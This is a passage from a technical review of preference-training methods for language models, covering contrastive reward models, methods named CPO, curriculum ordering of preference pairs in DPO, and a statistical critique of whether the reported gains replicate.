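Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. They report that rewards were more stable during training and that the final models performed "slightly better" according to GPT-4, with SimCSE on the responses doing best overall. They present the results only as charts. The contrastive reward models used a batch size of 16 and the others 32, so the loss was not the only difference between them. Wang and colleagues call their evaluation incomplete and less rigorous than they would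 like.

The same report has more detailed evidence on noisy labels. It defines a pair's preference strength as its average margin across ten reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data in different random orders. This average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models collectively disagreed with the label. In the validation data, GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels on the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% on pairs near zero and 95.6% on the 500 with the highest.

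They used this measure to decide where to apply label smoothing. One variant smoothed only the labels with negative strength, and another reversed suspicious labels. This avoids the main weakness of a constant ε, which also lowers confidence in obvious preferences. They also found smoothing useful on the strongest pairs, where the reward model otherwise fitted the training data almost immediately and learned superficial patterns.

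A further variant subtracts the preference strength μ̂ from the margin:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r-\hat\mu\big)$$

Clear preferences then need a larger difference in score. The paper's formula puts μ̂ outside the sigmoid, presumably a misprint, since there it would be a constant with no effect on training. Wang and colleagues report that the margin helped on almost all kinds of data, but used alone it did not prevent overfitting to wrong labels. Accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined, as it did with the ordinary loss. The versions that corrected or smoothed labels remained stable.

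In the final comparison, all four combinations of these techniques clearly improved the language model's answers to harmful prompts. The gains on helpful prompts were smaller, and the test used only 100 such prompts, too few to detect a modest gain. None of the four combinations shows how much contrastive learning contributed on its own, which Wang and colleagues tested separately.

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) uses the contrastive term for a more specific purpose, which is to train scores that approximate the model's expected future reward. Each score measures how well a partial response and its next step fit with a later state. The representation then carries information about what is likely to come later in a response, which the ordinary loss on complete responses does not explicitly require.

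### The methods called CPO

Several unrelated methods share the abbreviation CPO, and two share the full name.

| Method | What it compares | Main difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference optimization, Xu and colleagues, 2024 | A better and a worse translation of the same text | No reference model, and an added supervised term |
| Contrastive preference optimization, Feng and colleagues, 2025 | A human-written text and several artificial alternatives | Many negatives and no preference labels |
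| Controllable preference optimization, Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Responses judged on several objectives | Control over the balance between objectives |
| Contrastive policy optimization, 2025 | A matching document and unrelated ones | Trains text representations |

The translation method uses the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c|x)-\beta\log\pi(y_r|x)\big)-\log\pi(y_c|x)$$

Without a reference model, nothing in the first term keeps the language model close to its starting point, so the second term has to keep the chosen translation likely. Chen and colleagues tested a similar term in chat and reported the results in an appendix. Removing the reference model from InfoNCA lowered its MT-bench score from 7.63 to 4.65, below the score of the SFT model before preference training. Adding a supervised term raised it to 7.15.

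The last method in the table, from *GRACE* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to bring a search query's representation closer to that of a relevant document. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) uses a similarly named idea. During reinforcement learning, it adjusts a response's reward by a penalty calculated from the rewards of baseline answers to the same prompt, without changing the preference loss.

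Feng and colleagues' method needs only ordinary text or example answers. It creates negatives by sampling answers from the model, taking other examples from the batch, replacing 15% of the tokens or cutting an answer short. The basic loss is InfoNCA with a hard target on the human-written answer. A second version ranks the negatives by how similar their embeddings are to that of the human answer and applies the Plackett-Luce loss, so it has the same form as DPO for full rankings.

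OpenLlama-3B was trained on Dolly, a set of instructions with human-written answers. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-3.5 then compared the model's answers with the human ones.

| Training | Negatives per example | Steps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | None | 200 | 50.5 |
| Next-word prediction | None | 1,000 | 52.2 |
| DPO | 1 deliberately unhelpful answer | 1,000 | 55.5 |
| CPO, unranked | 11 of the model's own answers | 200 | 56.0 |
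| CPO, ranked | 11 of the model's own answers | 200 | 64.3 |
| CPO, unranked | 11 of mixed types | 1,000 | 57.6 |
| CPO, ranked | 11 of mixed types | 1,000 | 60.8 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the lead over DPO to the larger number of negatives. But without ranking, eleven negatives did no better than DPO's one, given a sampling interval of about ±4 points for the gap between two models. The large gain came from ranking the model's own answers, which added 8.3 points with the number of negatives and training steps unchanged. Ranking the mixed negatives added 3.2 points, which is within that interval. On the smaller GPT2-XL, ranked CPO scored 50.6% and next-word prediction 47.1%, also too close to distinguish, while DPO scored 38.3%.

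## Curriculum learning and the ordering of preference pairs

Unlike contrastive objectives, which change what a model compares, curriculum learning keeps the same comparisons and reorders them, usually putting the easy ones first. But sorting the data tends to change more than the order. The model may train on the hard pairs less often, learn less from them because they come late in training, or never reach them. A gain from a curriculum could come from any of these changes.

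### Easy examples first in computer vision

In 2009, Bengio and colleagues proposed training neural networks the way teachers teach pupils, starting with easy examples and gradually adding harder ones. In one of their tests, a network learned to recognise squares, circles and equilateral triangles before it saw rectangles, ellipses and irregular triangles. They hoped this would speed up training and produce a better network.

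Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *When Do Curricula Work?*, training more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored each image's difficulty by how consistently other networks classified it correctly when it was left out of their training data. A pacing function then set how many images were available at each stage of training. They tried 180 pacing functions with three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. They trained each combination three times.

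The random order is the important control. Unlike in ordinary shuffled training, the set of available images still grows over time. If the random order does as well as the easy-first order, the gain comes from this growth rather than from the difficulty scores.

With so many combinations, the best one would beat the average ordinary run by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 ordinary classifiers, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the baseline. After the equivalent of 100 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, no order or pacing function beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. A random order had the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

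There were two exceptions. When training lasted only five passes over the data, the easy-first order beat ordinary training, but the hard-first order did not. With a single pass, the easy-first order's advantage grew, but the random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with a small set of images.

The other exception was label noise. When 20% to 80% of the labels were randomised, the easy-first order did much better than the others. But at noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best pacing functions kept the noisy images out for the whole of training, so they helped by dropping data rather than postponing it. Both exceptions also appeared on larger collections of food photographs.

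Preference training looks more like the exceptions than the rule, since developers often make only one pass through the data and many of the labels are disputed. But the resemblance is only partial, because a language model already has most of its abilities before it sees a preference pair, while a classifier trained from random parameters has barely begun to learn after one pass.

### What makes a preference pair hard

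Researchers have measured the difficulty of a preference pair in several ways. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, mostly used the gap between the ratings that GPT-4 or human annotators gave the two responses, treating pairs with a small gap as hard. They also tried the gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), which applies the idea to image generators, ranks the images for each prompt with a reward model and treats closely ranked images as hard pairs.

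Other measures depend on the model in training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of the data and used their DPO loss on the other half as the measure. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had the untrained model answer each prompt and checked whether its answer was closer in meaning to the chosen response or to the rejected one.

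An example from UltraFeedback shows how much these measures can differ. The prompt is "Hello! How have you been?" The chosen response explains that an AI has no feelings and offers to help. The rejected response says the AI is doing well and asks how the user is. Both were rated 7.0.

| Measure of difficulty | Likely verdict on the greeting pair |
|---|---|
| Gap in ratings | As hard as possible, because the gap is zero |
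| Gap in log-probability | Hard, because the chosen response is almost five times as long and so probably much less likely |
| Loss of a model trained on other pairs | Easy, if the other pairs regularly favour such disclaimers |
| Distance in meaning between the responses | Easy, because one denies having feelings and the other reports them |
| Difficulty of the prompt | Easy |

A zero gap also doesn't show whether a pair is mislabeled or just subtle. Many people would prefer the friendly reply, in which case the first pair's label is wrong. In another UltraFeedback pair, the chosen response has "infuse ideas into" a session and the rejected one has "infuse ideas to" it. The chosen response is slightly better English, but both were rated 8.0. A curriculum based on ratings puts both pairs at the very end, even though the first might teach the model something false and the second might teach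 it a subtle distinction.

On average, the measures agree better than this. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that pairs with a large rating gap in UltraFeedback also tended to have a large reward gap and a low DPO loss. But pairs with a larger rating gap had responses closer in meaning, which Pang and colleagues found counterintuitive and attributed to the limits of the embedding model.

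The difficulty of a prompt is separate from the difficulty of telling its responses apart, since even a simple question can have two nearly equal answers. A two-dimensional curriculum, an idea from 2025, therefore sorts the data by both prompt complexity and how easily the responses can be told apart. With three levels of each, the nine groups of pairs can be ordered in 42 ways without putting any group ahead of one that is at least as easy on both measures. Trying several of these orders and reporting the best would require the kind of baseline that Wu and colleagues built.

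### Curri-DPO and the moving reference model

Pattnaik and colleagues introduced the best-known curriculum for DPO, Curri-DPO. It takes four rated responses to each prompt and pairs the best with each of the others. The model trains first on the pairs with the worst response, then on those with the third-best, and finally on those with the second-best. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference model for the next.

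Curri-DPO scored 7.43 on MT-bench with Zephyr-7B. Its win rates exceeded those of standard DPO by up to 7.5% on the WizardLM test set and 5.1% on UltraFeedback. But standard DPO used one pair per prompt, while Curri-DPO used three, trained on them in a particular order, and changed the reference model during training. Pattnaik and colleagues report that all three differences helped and that pooling the pairs alone was not enough. Using all six possible pairs per prompt added very little.

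Curri-DPO's MT-bench score is close to what DPO can reach without a curriculum. Chen and colleagues' DPO models scored 7.34 with one pair per prompt and 7.22 with the same three kinds of pair as Curri-DPO, in no particular order. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points on 80 questions is small.

Refreshing the reference model is a substantial change in its own right. In the derivation of DPO, the ideal model after one stage is proportional to the reference model times exp(*r*/β). If that model becomes the reference and a second stage teaches the same reward *r*, the result is

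$$\pi_2(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

Three such stages give exp(3*r*/β), the same as a single stage with β divided by three. To the extent that the stages teach the same preferences, refreshing the reference model lets the language model move up to three times as far from its starting point. It also resets every margin to zero, which returns pairs whose gradient weight had shrunk to a weight of 0.5. Neither effect depends on ordering the pairs by difficulty. A fair test of the ordering would compare the curriculum with randomly ordered pairs on the same refresh schedule, or with ordinary DPO at a lower β.

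### Leaving out the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues first asked whether preference pairs have a stable difficulty. They trained each of four language models ten times, varying the data and the random seed. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the DPO margin stayed above 0.4, where *p* is about 0.6. The models learned the pairs in a consistent order, much as Wu and colleagues had found with images.

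Recording this step for a whole data set would take a lot of compute, so they used each pair's average held-out loss instead. They split the training data in half, trained a DPO model on each half and measured its loss on the other, then repeated this with two more random splits. A pair's average loss correlated at about 0.93 with the step at which the models learned it. The six half-length training runs take as much compute as three ordinary ones.

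They then compared three treatments of the data:

- all the pairs in random order, which is ordinary DPO
- all the pairs, sorted from easy to hard
- only the easiest 50 or 60%, in random order

All the runs made one pass through their data, with three seeds each, on four models and two data sets. A reward model judged the answers. The sorted runs did about as well as shuffled runs trained only on easy pairs until they reached the hard pairs, when their performance fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from excluding hard pairs, not from the order. This comparison is the most informative control in the work on curricula for DPO, and its result matches what Wu and colleagues found for noisy images.

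It is less clear why the hard pairs do harm. Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabelled. To test for wrong labels, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, but this did not prevent the drop. However, reversing the labels could only have helped if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would raise the error rate to 70%.

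Two more selective checks also suggest that wrong labels are not the main problem. Reversing labels chosen by a reward model raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.9 on Llama-3-8B. Label smoothing raised it by 0.1 points on Mistral-7B and lowered it by 0.5 on Llama-3-8B. However, the smoothing assumed that 40% of all labels were wrong, well above the estimates from disagreement between judges.

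Gao and colleagues also mixed random pairs into every batch of the sorted data, in case the model was forgetting the easy pairs, and varied the learning rate. Neither change helped. Learning-rate decay can't explain the drop, since smaller updates late in training would reduce the harm from the hard pairs.

The evidence for the role of capacity comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The best share of the data to use, starting from the easiest pairs, rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. These shares are the peaks of parabolas fitted to ten runs per model. A limit on capacity would produce this pattern, but so would larger models being better at recognising mislabelled pairs. If ranking pairs by a larger model's loss puts the mislabelled ones in a smaller group at the hard end, that model can safely use more of the data.

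The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, ordered from easy to hard. On Arena-Hard it scored 17.0 with Mistral-7B and 24.1 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 10.4 and 15.9 for DPO, and both gains exceed the sampling error. The length-corrected gains on AlpacaEval 2 were also large, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, but they may be inflated because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off partly using results on the same 805 prompts. They acknowledge that the method tends to produce longer answers.

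Pang and colleagues later ran Selective DPO as a baseline, using the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues had released. Both teams took their DPO results or models from the SimPO team, so their DPO baselines are probably the same models scored by different judges.

| Model | Tested by | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | Selective DPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
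| Llama-3-8B | Gao and colleagues | 18.2 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Pang and colleagues | 9.4 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Gao and colleagues | 15.1 | 27.1 | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Pang and colleagues | 5.1 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

The advantage disappeared in all four comparisons. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which may treat long answers differently. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO still had a higher raw win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (30.4% against 16.8%), but correcting for length removed the lead. Pang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. On a stronger version of Llama-3-8B, already trained to follow instructions, their Selective DPO model scored only 3.3% after correction for length, against 19.5% for DPO, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method.

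### Imitating the close pairs

Pang and colleagues, who proposed the rival method MixDPO, object that close pairs still contain useful information, but they accept that DPO handles these pairs badly. When they trained Llama-3-8B on three samples of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs each, the sample with the largest rating gaps gave the best results and the sample with the smallest gaps gave the worst. They suspect that training on close pairs makes the chosen response less likely, an effect that Razin and colleagues traced to responses with similar internal representations.

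MixDPO therefore sorts the pairs by rating gap and applies DPO until the gap falls below 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, about an eighth of the data, it switches to supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen response.

Since 0.5 is the smallest non-zero gap in these ratings, the "difficult" pairs are exact ties. For a tie, the ratings gave no reason to mark either response as chosen. DPO would still train the model to prefer one, whereas training the model to imitate that response is harmless if both are good. Imitation is a sensible way to handle ties, but this method provides little evidence about close, correctly labelled pairs, which are still trained with DPO.

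| Method, on Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.0 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5, two tenths of the data swapped | 8.7 | 30.3 |

MixDPO beat DPO by five points on length-controlled score, which is more than the sampling error. On Arena-Hard, it scored 16.6 and DPO scored 20.4. That deficit is within the sampling error, but it doesn't support the paper's claim of consistent improvement on all three benchmarks.

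The other rows show that the gain is fragile. With the threshold raised to 1.0, the model scored below DPO after correction for length. At 1.5, where imitation covered half of the data, its raw win rate was lower than the SFT model's. In the last row, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest to simulate errors in the ratings. The swap removed the entire length-controlled gain, though they regard the result as robust because it is comparable with the baselines. Either imitation helps only on the exact ties, or the results vary widely between training runs. The reported standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, not variation between runs.

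Two of those standard errors also look wrong. For the other Llama models, the reported errors match the formula for a success rate on 805 prompts. By that formula, MixDPO's raw win rate of 36.7% should have an error of about 1.7 points, but the paper gives 0.92. Selective DPO's 30.4% has a reported error of 1.76, which is larger than any set of 805 verdicts with that average could produce. The errors and the win rates may come from different runs.

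Pang and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of ordering from that of changing the loss. They report that sorting alone improved on random order, and that stopping before the difficult pairs was another option. Switching to an imitation loss for those pairs gave the best length-controlled result while barely lowering the raw win rate. The benefit from sorting appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that order hardly matters, but learning-rate decay could explain the difference.

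Pang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave from its peak to zero. Ignoring any warm-up at the start, the share of the total learning rate that falls after a fraction *a* of training is

$$(1-a) - \frac{\sin(\pi a)}{\pi}$$

| Part of training | Share of the total learning rate |
|---|---|
| First half | 82% |
| Last half | 18% |
| Last third | 6% |
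| Last tenth | 0.2% |

A decaying learning rate affects all pairs alike on average when the data is shuffled, but when pairs are sorted from easy to hard, it reduces the influence of the hard pairs because they come last. About half of the UltraFeedback pairs have a rating gap below 1.0, and they would get less than a fifth of the total learning rate. Sorting from easy to hard under this schedule is therefore close to leaving out the hardest pairs, which Gao and colleagues found helpful. Repeating the comparison with a constant learning rate would show whether the order itself has an effect.

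If a single schedule had covered all of MixDPO's training, the imitation phase would have received about 0.3% of the total learning rate, too little to change the model noticeably. That phase presumably had its own schedule, which would give the tied pairs far more influence than they had in the sorted DPO run. The comparison between imitating the tied pairs and training on them with DPO may therefore be uneven.

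The comparison of difficulty measures has a similar problem. MixDPO scored 14.4 when difficulty was measured by rating gaps, 8.8 by distance in meaning and 7.1 by reward gaps. Pang and colleagues attribute the reward-gap result mainly to the reward model. But they trained both alternatives to rating gaps with a learning rate of 10<sup>−7</sup>, a tenth of the rate in their main Llama-3-8B runs, so the experiment can't rank the measures.

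Imitation is not a general replacement for DPO in this setting either. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all the chosen responses, its length-controlled win rate fell to 0.3%. Pan and colleagues had found imitation almost as good as DPO, but they trained only on the response that a reward model ranked highest out of five.

### A comparison with equal steps

Kumar and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of training orders so far. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training had been removed. In one popular safety data set, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two responses, so they kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. This removed much of the label noise that could make a curriculum look useful.

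They compared five methods on the same pairs, with three seeds each. All methods trained for the same number of steps, except one that trained for slightly fewer on Yi. The table gives the rate of harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference model refreshed | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
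| DPO | Random | No | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Competence | Growing pool, easiest first | No | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Yes | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool within each | Yes | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Comparing the first two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of order. Sequential training cut the mean rate by 4.2 points with the same pairs, steps and reference model. On Llama and Yi, most of the differences were larger than the spread between seeds. On Qwen they were not, because DPO's results varied by 5 to 10 points between seeds.

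This is better evidence for easy-first ordering than any from the work on general chat. It doesn't establish that the direction matters, because none of the five methods presents the hardest pairs first. They also don't assign pairs at random to a growing pool or refreshed stages, the control that removed the apparent benefit in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

The growing pool changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when. At a fraction *t* of the way through training, it contains roughly the easiest √*t* of the data, and the trainer draws each batch at random from whatever is in the pool. Rank the pairs from *d* = 0 for the easiest to *d* = 1 for the hardest. A pair enters the pool at *t* = *d*², so relative to ordinary training the model sees it

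$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2(1-d)$$

times as often. The easiest pairs come up twice as often as they would in ordinary training, the median pair just as often, and the hardest almost never. Three quarters of all draws come from the easier half of the data. The competence method is therefore partly a milder version of Gao and colleagues' filter, and its large advantage over sequential training on Qwen may come from the reduced exposure to hard pairs. Staged-Competence does the same within each third of the data, but gives each third an equal number of steps.

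Refreshing the reference model has its own effect in these results. On held-out pairs, the gap between the log-probabilities of the safe and unsafe responses reached about 2.5 times its size under ordinary DPO, and it jumped visibly at the start of each new stage. That fits the calculation above, in which three stages can move the model up to three times as far. Ranking accuracy on those pairs rose by only one to three points. A DPO run with a lower β would show how much of the safety improvement comes from fitting the same preferences more strongly.

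Staged-Competence still has considerable practical benefits. It reduced the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak (attacks meant to get around a model's refusals) from 37.4% to 20.9%. The models almost never refused harmless requests, and their scores on two general benchmarks changed by about three points at most. With 75% of the data, Staged-Competence matched or beat full-data DPO on the two models tested, though the comparison used a single seed.

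### Prompts that give no signal

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers offers a reason for choosing prompts by difficulty that neither image classification nor DPO had. A classifier gets its strongest gradient from an image that it labels wrongly, and every pair in DPO starts with a gradient weight of 0.5. In GRPO, however, a prompt contributes nothing if the model's answers are all right or all wrong. For a prompt with success rate *s* and groups of *G* answers, the probability of a useful group is

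$$1 - s^G - (1-s)^G$$

| Success rate | Useful groups, with eight answers each | Answers generated per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 104 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |

A prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore takes about 13 times as many generated answers to learn from as one that it solves half the time. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws more prompts until the batch is full, but it still has to generate the discarded answers. Choosing prompts of medium difficulty in advance would avoid much of this wasted generation.

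Such a curriculum has to change as the model learns. A prompt that is too hard at the start may become useful once the model has practised on easier ones, and a useful prompt may become trivial. A single group of eight answers is also a poor guide to difficulty. If the model's success rate on a prompt is 10%, all eight answers will be wrong 43% of the time, so permanently dropping every prompt after one failed group would lose many that the model could learn from.

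The evidence for ordering prompts from easy to hard is weaker than the evidence for choosing prompts that give a training signal. Heckel and colleagues found a gain on arithmetic puzzles by favouring hard prompts, the reverse of an easy-first curriculum. A test of the order itself would compare an easy-first schedule with random selection among prompts that give mixed results, using the same number of generated answers for both.

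## How often the gains hold up in independent comparisons

The people who proposed the five techniques reported most of the gains. They also chose the data and benchmarks and decided how much effort to put into the baseline. Other researchers have published far fewer results, and some of those are much more informative than others.

### Three levels of evidence

A developer's own comparison can show that a method works in at least one setting, but it is weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere, because developers usually spend much longer tuning the new method than the alternatives.

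Researchers also test a method when they use it as a baseline for a competing one. They have little reason to tune the baseline carefully, so a poor result is only weak evidence against it. A good result is more persuasive because it runs against their interest, as when Qu and colleagues found that rDPO beat DPO on flipped labels.

The best evidence is a controlled test in which researchers with no method to promote give every method the same data, starting model and opportunity for tuning.

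Researchers do not always rerun a method they use as a baseline. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) published results for nine preference methods on four models in *SimPO*, and Gao and colleagues copied most of the comparison figures in their main table from that paper. One training run can therefore appear in several papers, and counting each appearance as a replication would exaggerate the evidence.

### Earlier cases in which the gains disappeared

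Researchers in other parts of machine learning have tested whole families of proposed improvements under equal conditions. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared losses for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They used the same network architecture for every loss and searched for good settings for each one on each data set. With enough tuning and restarts, most of the losses reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a loss from the paper that introduced GANs. Which loss scored best could depend on how many settings they tried.

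*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) compared losses for training image representations, including contrastive losses, under equal conditions. The newer losses were at best slightly better than much older ones.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer, the standard language model architecture, in a shared code base. Many brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 19 newer changes on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Only two beat the baseline after correction for the number of comparisons, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

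Even the gain from Softpick, the one change that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, is less certain than it looks. Zhao and colleagues based the correction on a standard deviation estimated from three baseline runs, but treated that estimate as exact. Their direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying this by 19, the number of comparisons, gives 0.10, which is not significant.

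Lucic and colleagues tuned the training settings for each loss, while Zhao and colleagues used the same settings throughout. Sharing settings is simpler and takes less compute, but settings originally chosen for the baseline can favour it, because a new method may need a different learning rate to show its benefit.

### How tuning can look like a better method

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary DPO depends on its settings. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with different combinations of learning rate and β, then rated the models on the Elo scale, which converts a gap in rating into a probability of winning.

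| Comparison, 4-billion-parameter model | Elo gap | Implied win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings against worst settings | 295 | 84.5% |
| DPO against the SFT model it started from | 176 | 73.3% |

The choice of settings mattered more than the whole DPO stage. With the worst settings, DPO produced a model that scored below its starting point. Some of the 295-point range is noise, because each of the 16 combinations had only one training run and the range compares the best with the worst. Even if all 16 were equally good, random variation would produce a range of about 3.5 standard deviations.

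Good settings also failed to transfer reliably between data sets. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination of settings that worked best with one preference data set was the worst of the nine tested on UltraFeedback. Validation loss, the usual guide during training, was a poor way to choose settings. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss gave the worst chat results. A team that borrows its DPO settings from another paper can therefore unintentionally make the baseline much weaker.

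A simple calculation shows how large the resulting illusion can be. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of two points. The developers try several settings for the new method, report the best score and run the baseline once. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected lead is:

| Settings tried for the new method | Expected lead over the baseline |
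|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |

The tuned model may really be better than the untuned baseline, but the baseline would have improved just as much with the same tuning. Any part of this lead that comes from lucky runs will disappear when someone trains the model again.

A failed baseline can produce a much larger gap. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO averaged 24.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 35.9 for contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and 36.4 for SimPO. The DPO model scored close to guessing on two of them, with 22.7% on ARC, a science test with mostly four options per question, and 11.7% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. But it solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, slightly more than the CPO model did, so a fault in the run or its evaluation is a more likely explanation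 for the low scores than a weakness of DPO. The paper reports that its modification raised the average by 12.2 points for DPO, 0.4 for CPO and 0.01 for SimPO.

### Li's comparison of 20 losses

Li ran a controlled comparison of 20 losses, including DPO and several of the borrowed techniques, with five seeds for each. Every run started from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and used preference pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems. All runs used the same code, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and were scored by accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

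The table shows the losses most relevant to the five techniques, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring losses. The intervals are calculated from the reported means and standard deviations and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | +1.3 to +6.9 |
| CPO | 51.4 | +1.7 | −1.2 to +4.6 |
| RobustDPO | 50.9 | +1.1 | −2.1 to +4.3 |
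| cDPO | 50.7 | +1.0 | −2.1 to +4.0 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | +0.1 | −3.3 to +3.5 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| FocalPO | 47.0 | −2.7 | −6.9 to +1.5 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, no loss was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and estimates the effect at about one point.

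Two of the labels are ambiguous. Li describes RobustDPO as "distributionally robust", which usually means protected against a shift in the data, so it may not be the rDPO of Chowdhury and colleagues. A separate entry called RDPO scored 3.0 points below DPO, which is also not a significant difference. For FocalPO, Li mentions only focal loss and does not give the direction of the weighting. If this is the published version, the result resembles one in the FocalPO paper, where the Llama-3 model trained with FocalPO scored 2.8 points lower on GSM8K than the one trained with DPO. Neither deficit is statistically significant.

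### What five seeds can detect

Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point. The reported variation is too large for that. A typical standard deviation between seeds is about 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference between two means is

$$2.2\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

With so few runs, an observed difference must be about 2.3 standard errors, or 3.2 points, to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The true difference must be larger still for the experiment to reach it reliably.

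| Test | Observed gap needed for significance | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Corrected for 19 comparisons | 6.0 points | 7.5 points |

Even without the correction, the chance of detecting a true one-point gain is about 10%. Raising it to 80% would take about 75 seeds per loss.

The stricter threshold suits a test of whether any of the 19 alternatives beats DPO, since one in twenty useless methods would pass the ordinary test by chance. It is stricter than necessary for a reader interested only in label smoothing. Neither test shows that the loss functions are equivalent. Taken at face value, the results rule out a five-point gain from cDPO on this task, but they are compatible with a three-point gain or a two-point drop. The experiment can't support an estimate as precise as Li's one-point effect.

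### Were the seeds independent?

The calculation assumes that each seed produced an independent training run, but Li found a bug that casts doubt on this. The PyTorch component that shuffles the data used its default seed in every run because the training program didn't set a different one. Runs with different seeds therefore processed the data in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final loss value was identical to the last digit across all five seeds.

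This is hard to reconcile with the results table, in which every loss has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Li had each model always choose its most probable next token, so identical models should give identical answers. Elsewhere, Li reports that DPO at this size scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds before the bug was fixed, but in the comparison of 20 losses, DPO has a mean of 49.76% and a standard deviation of 2.27 points. Li does not explain the difference, so the five results may reflect something other than variation in training.

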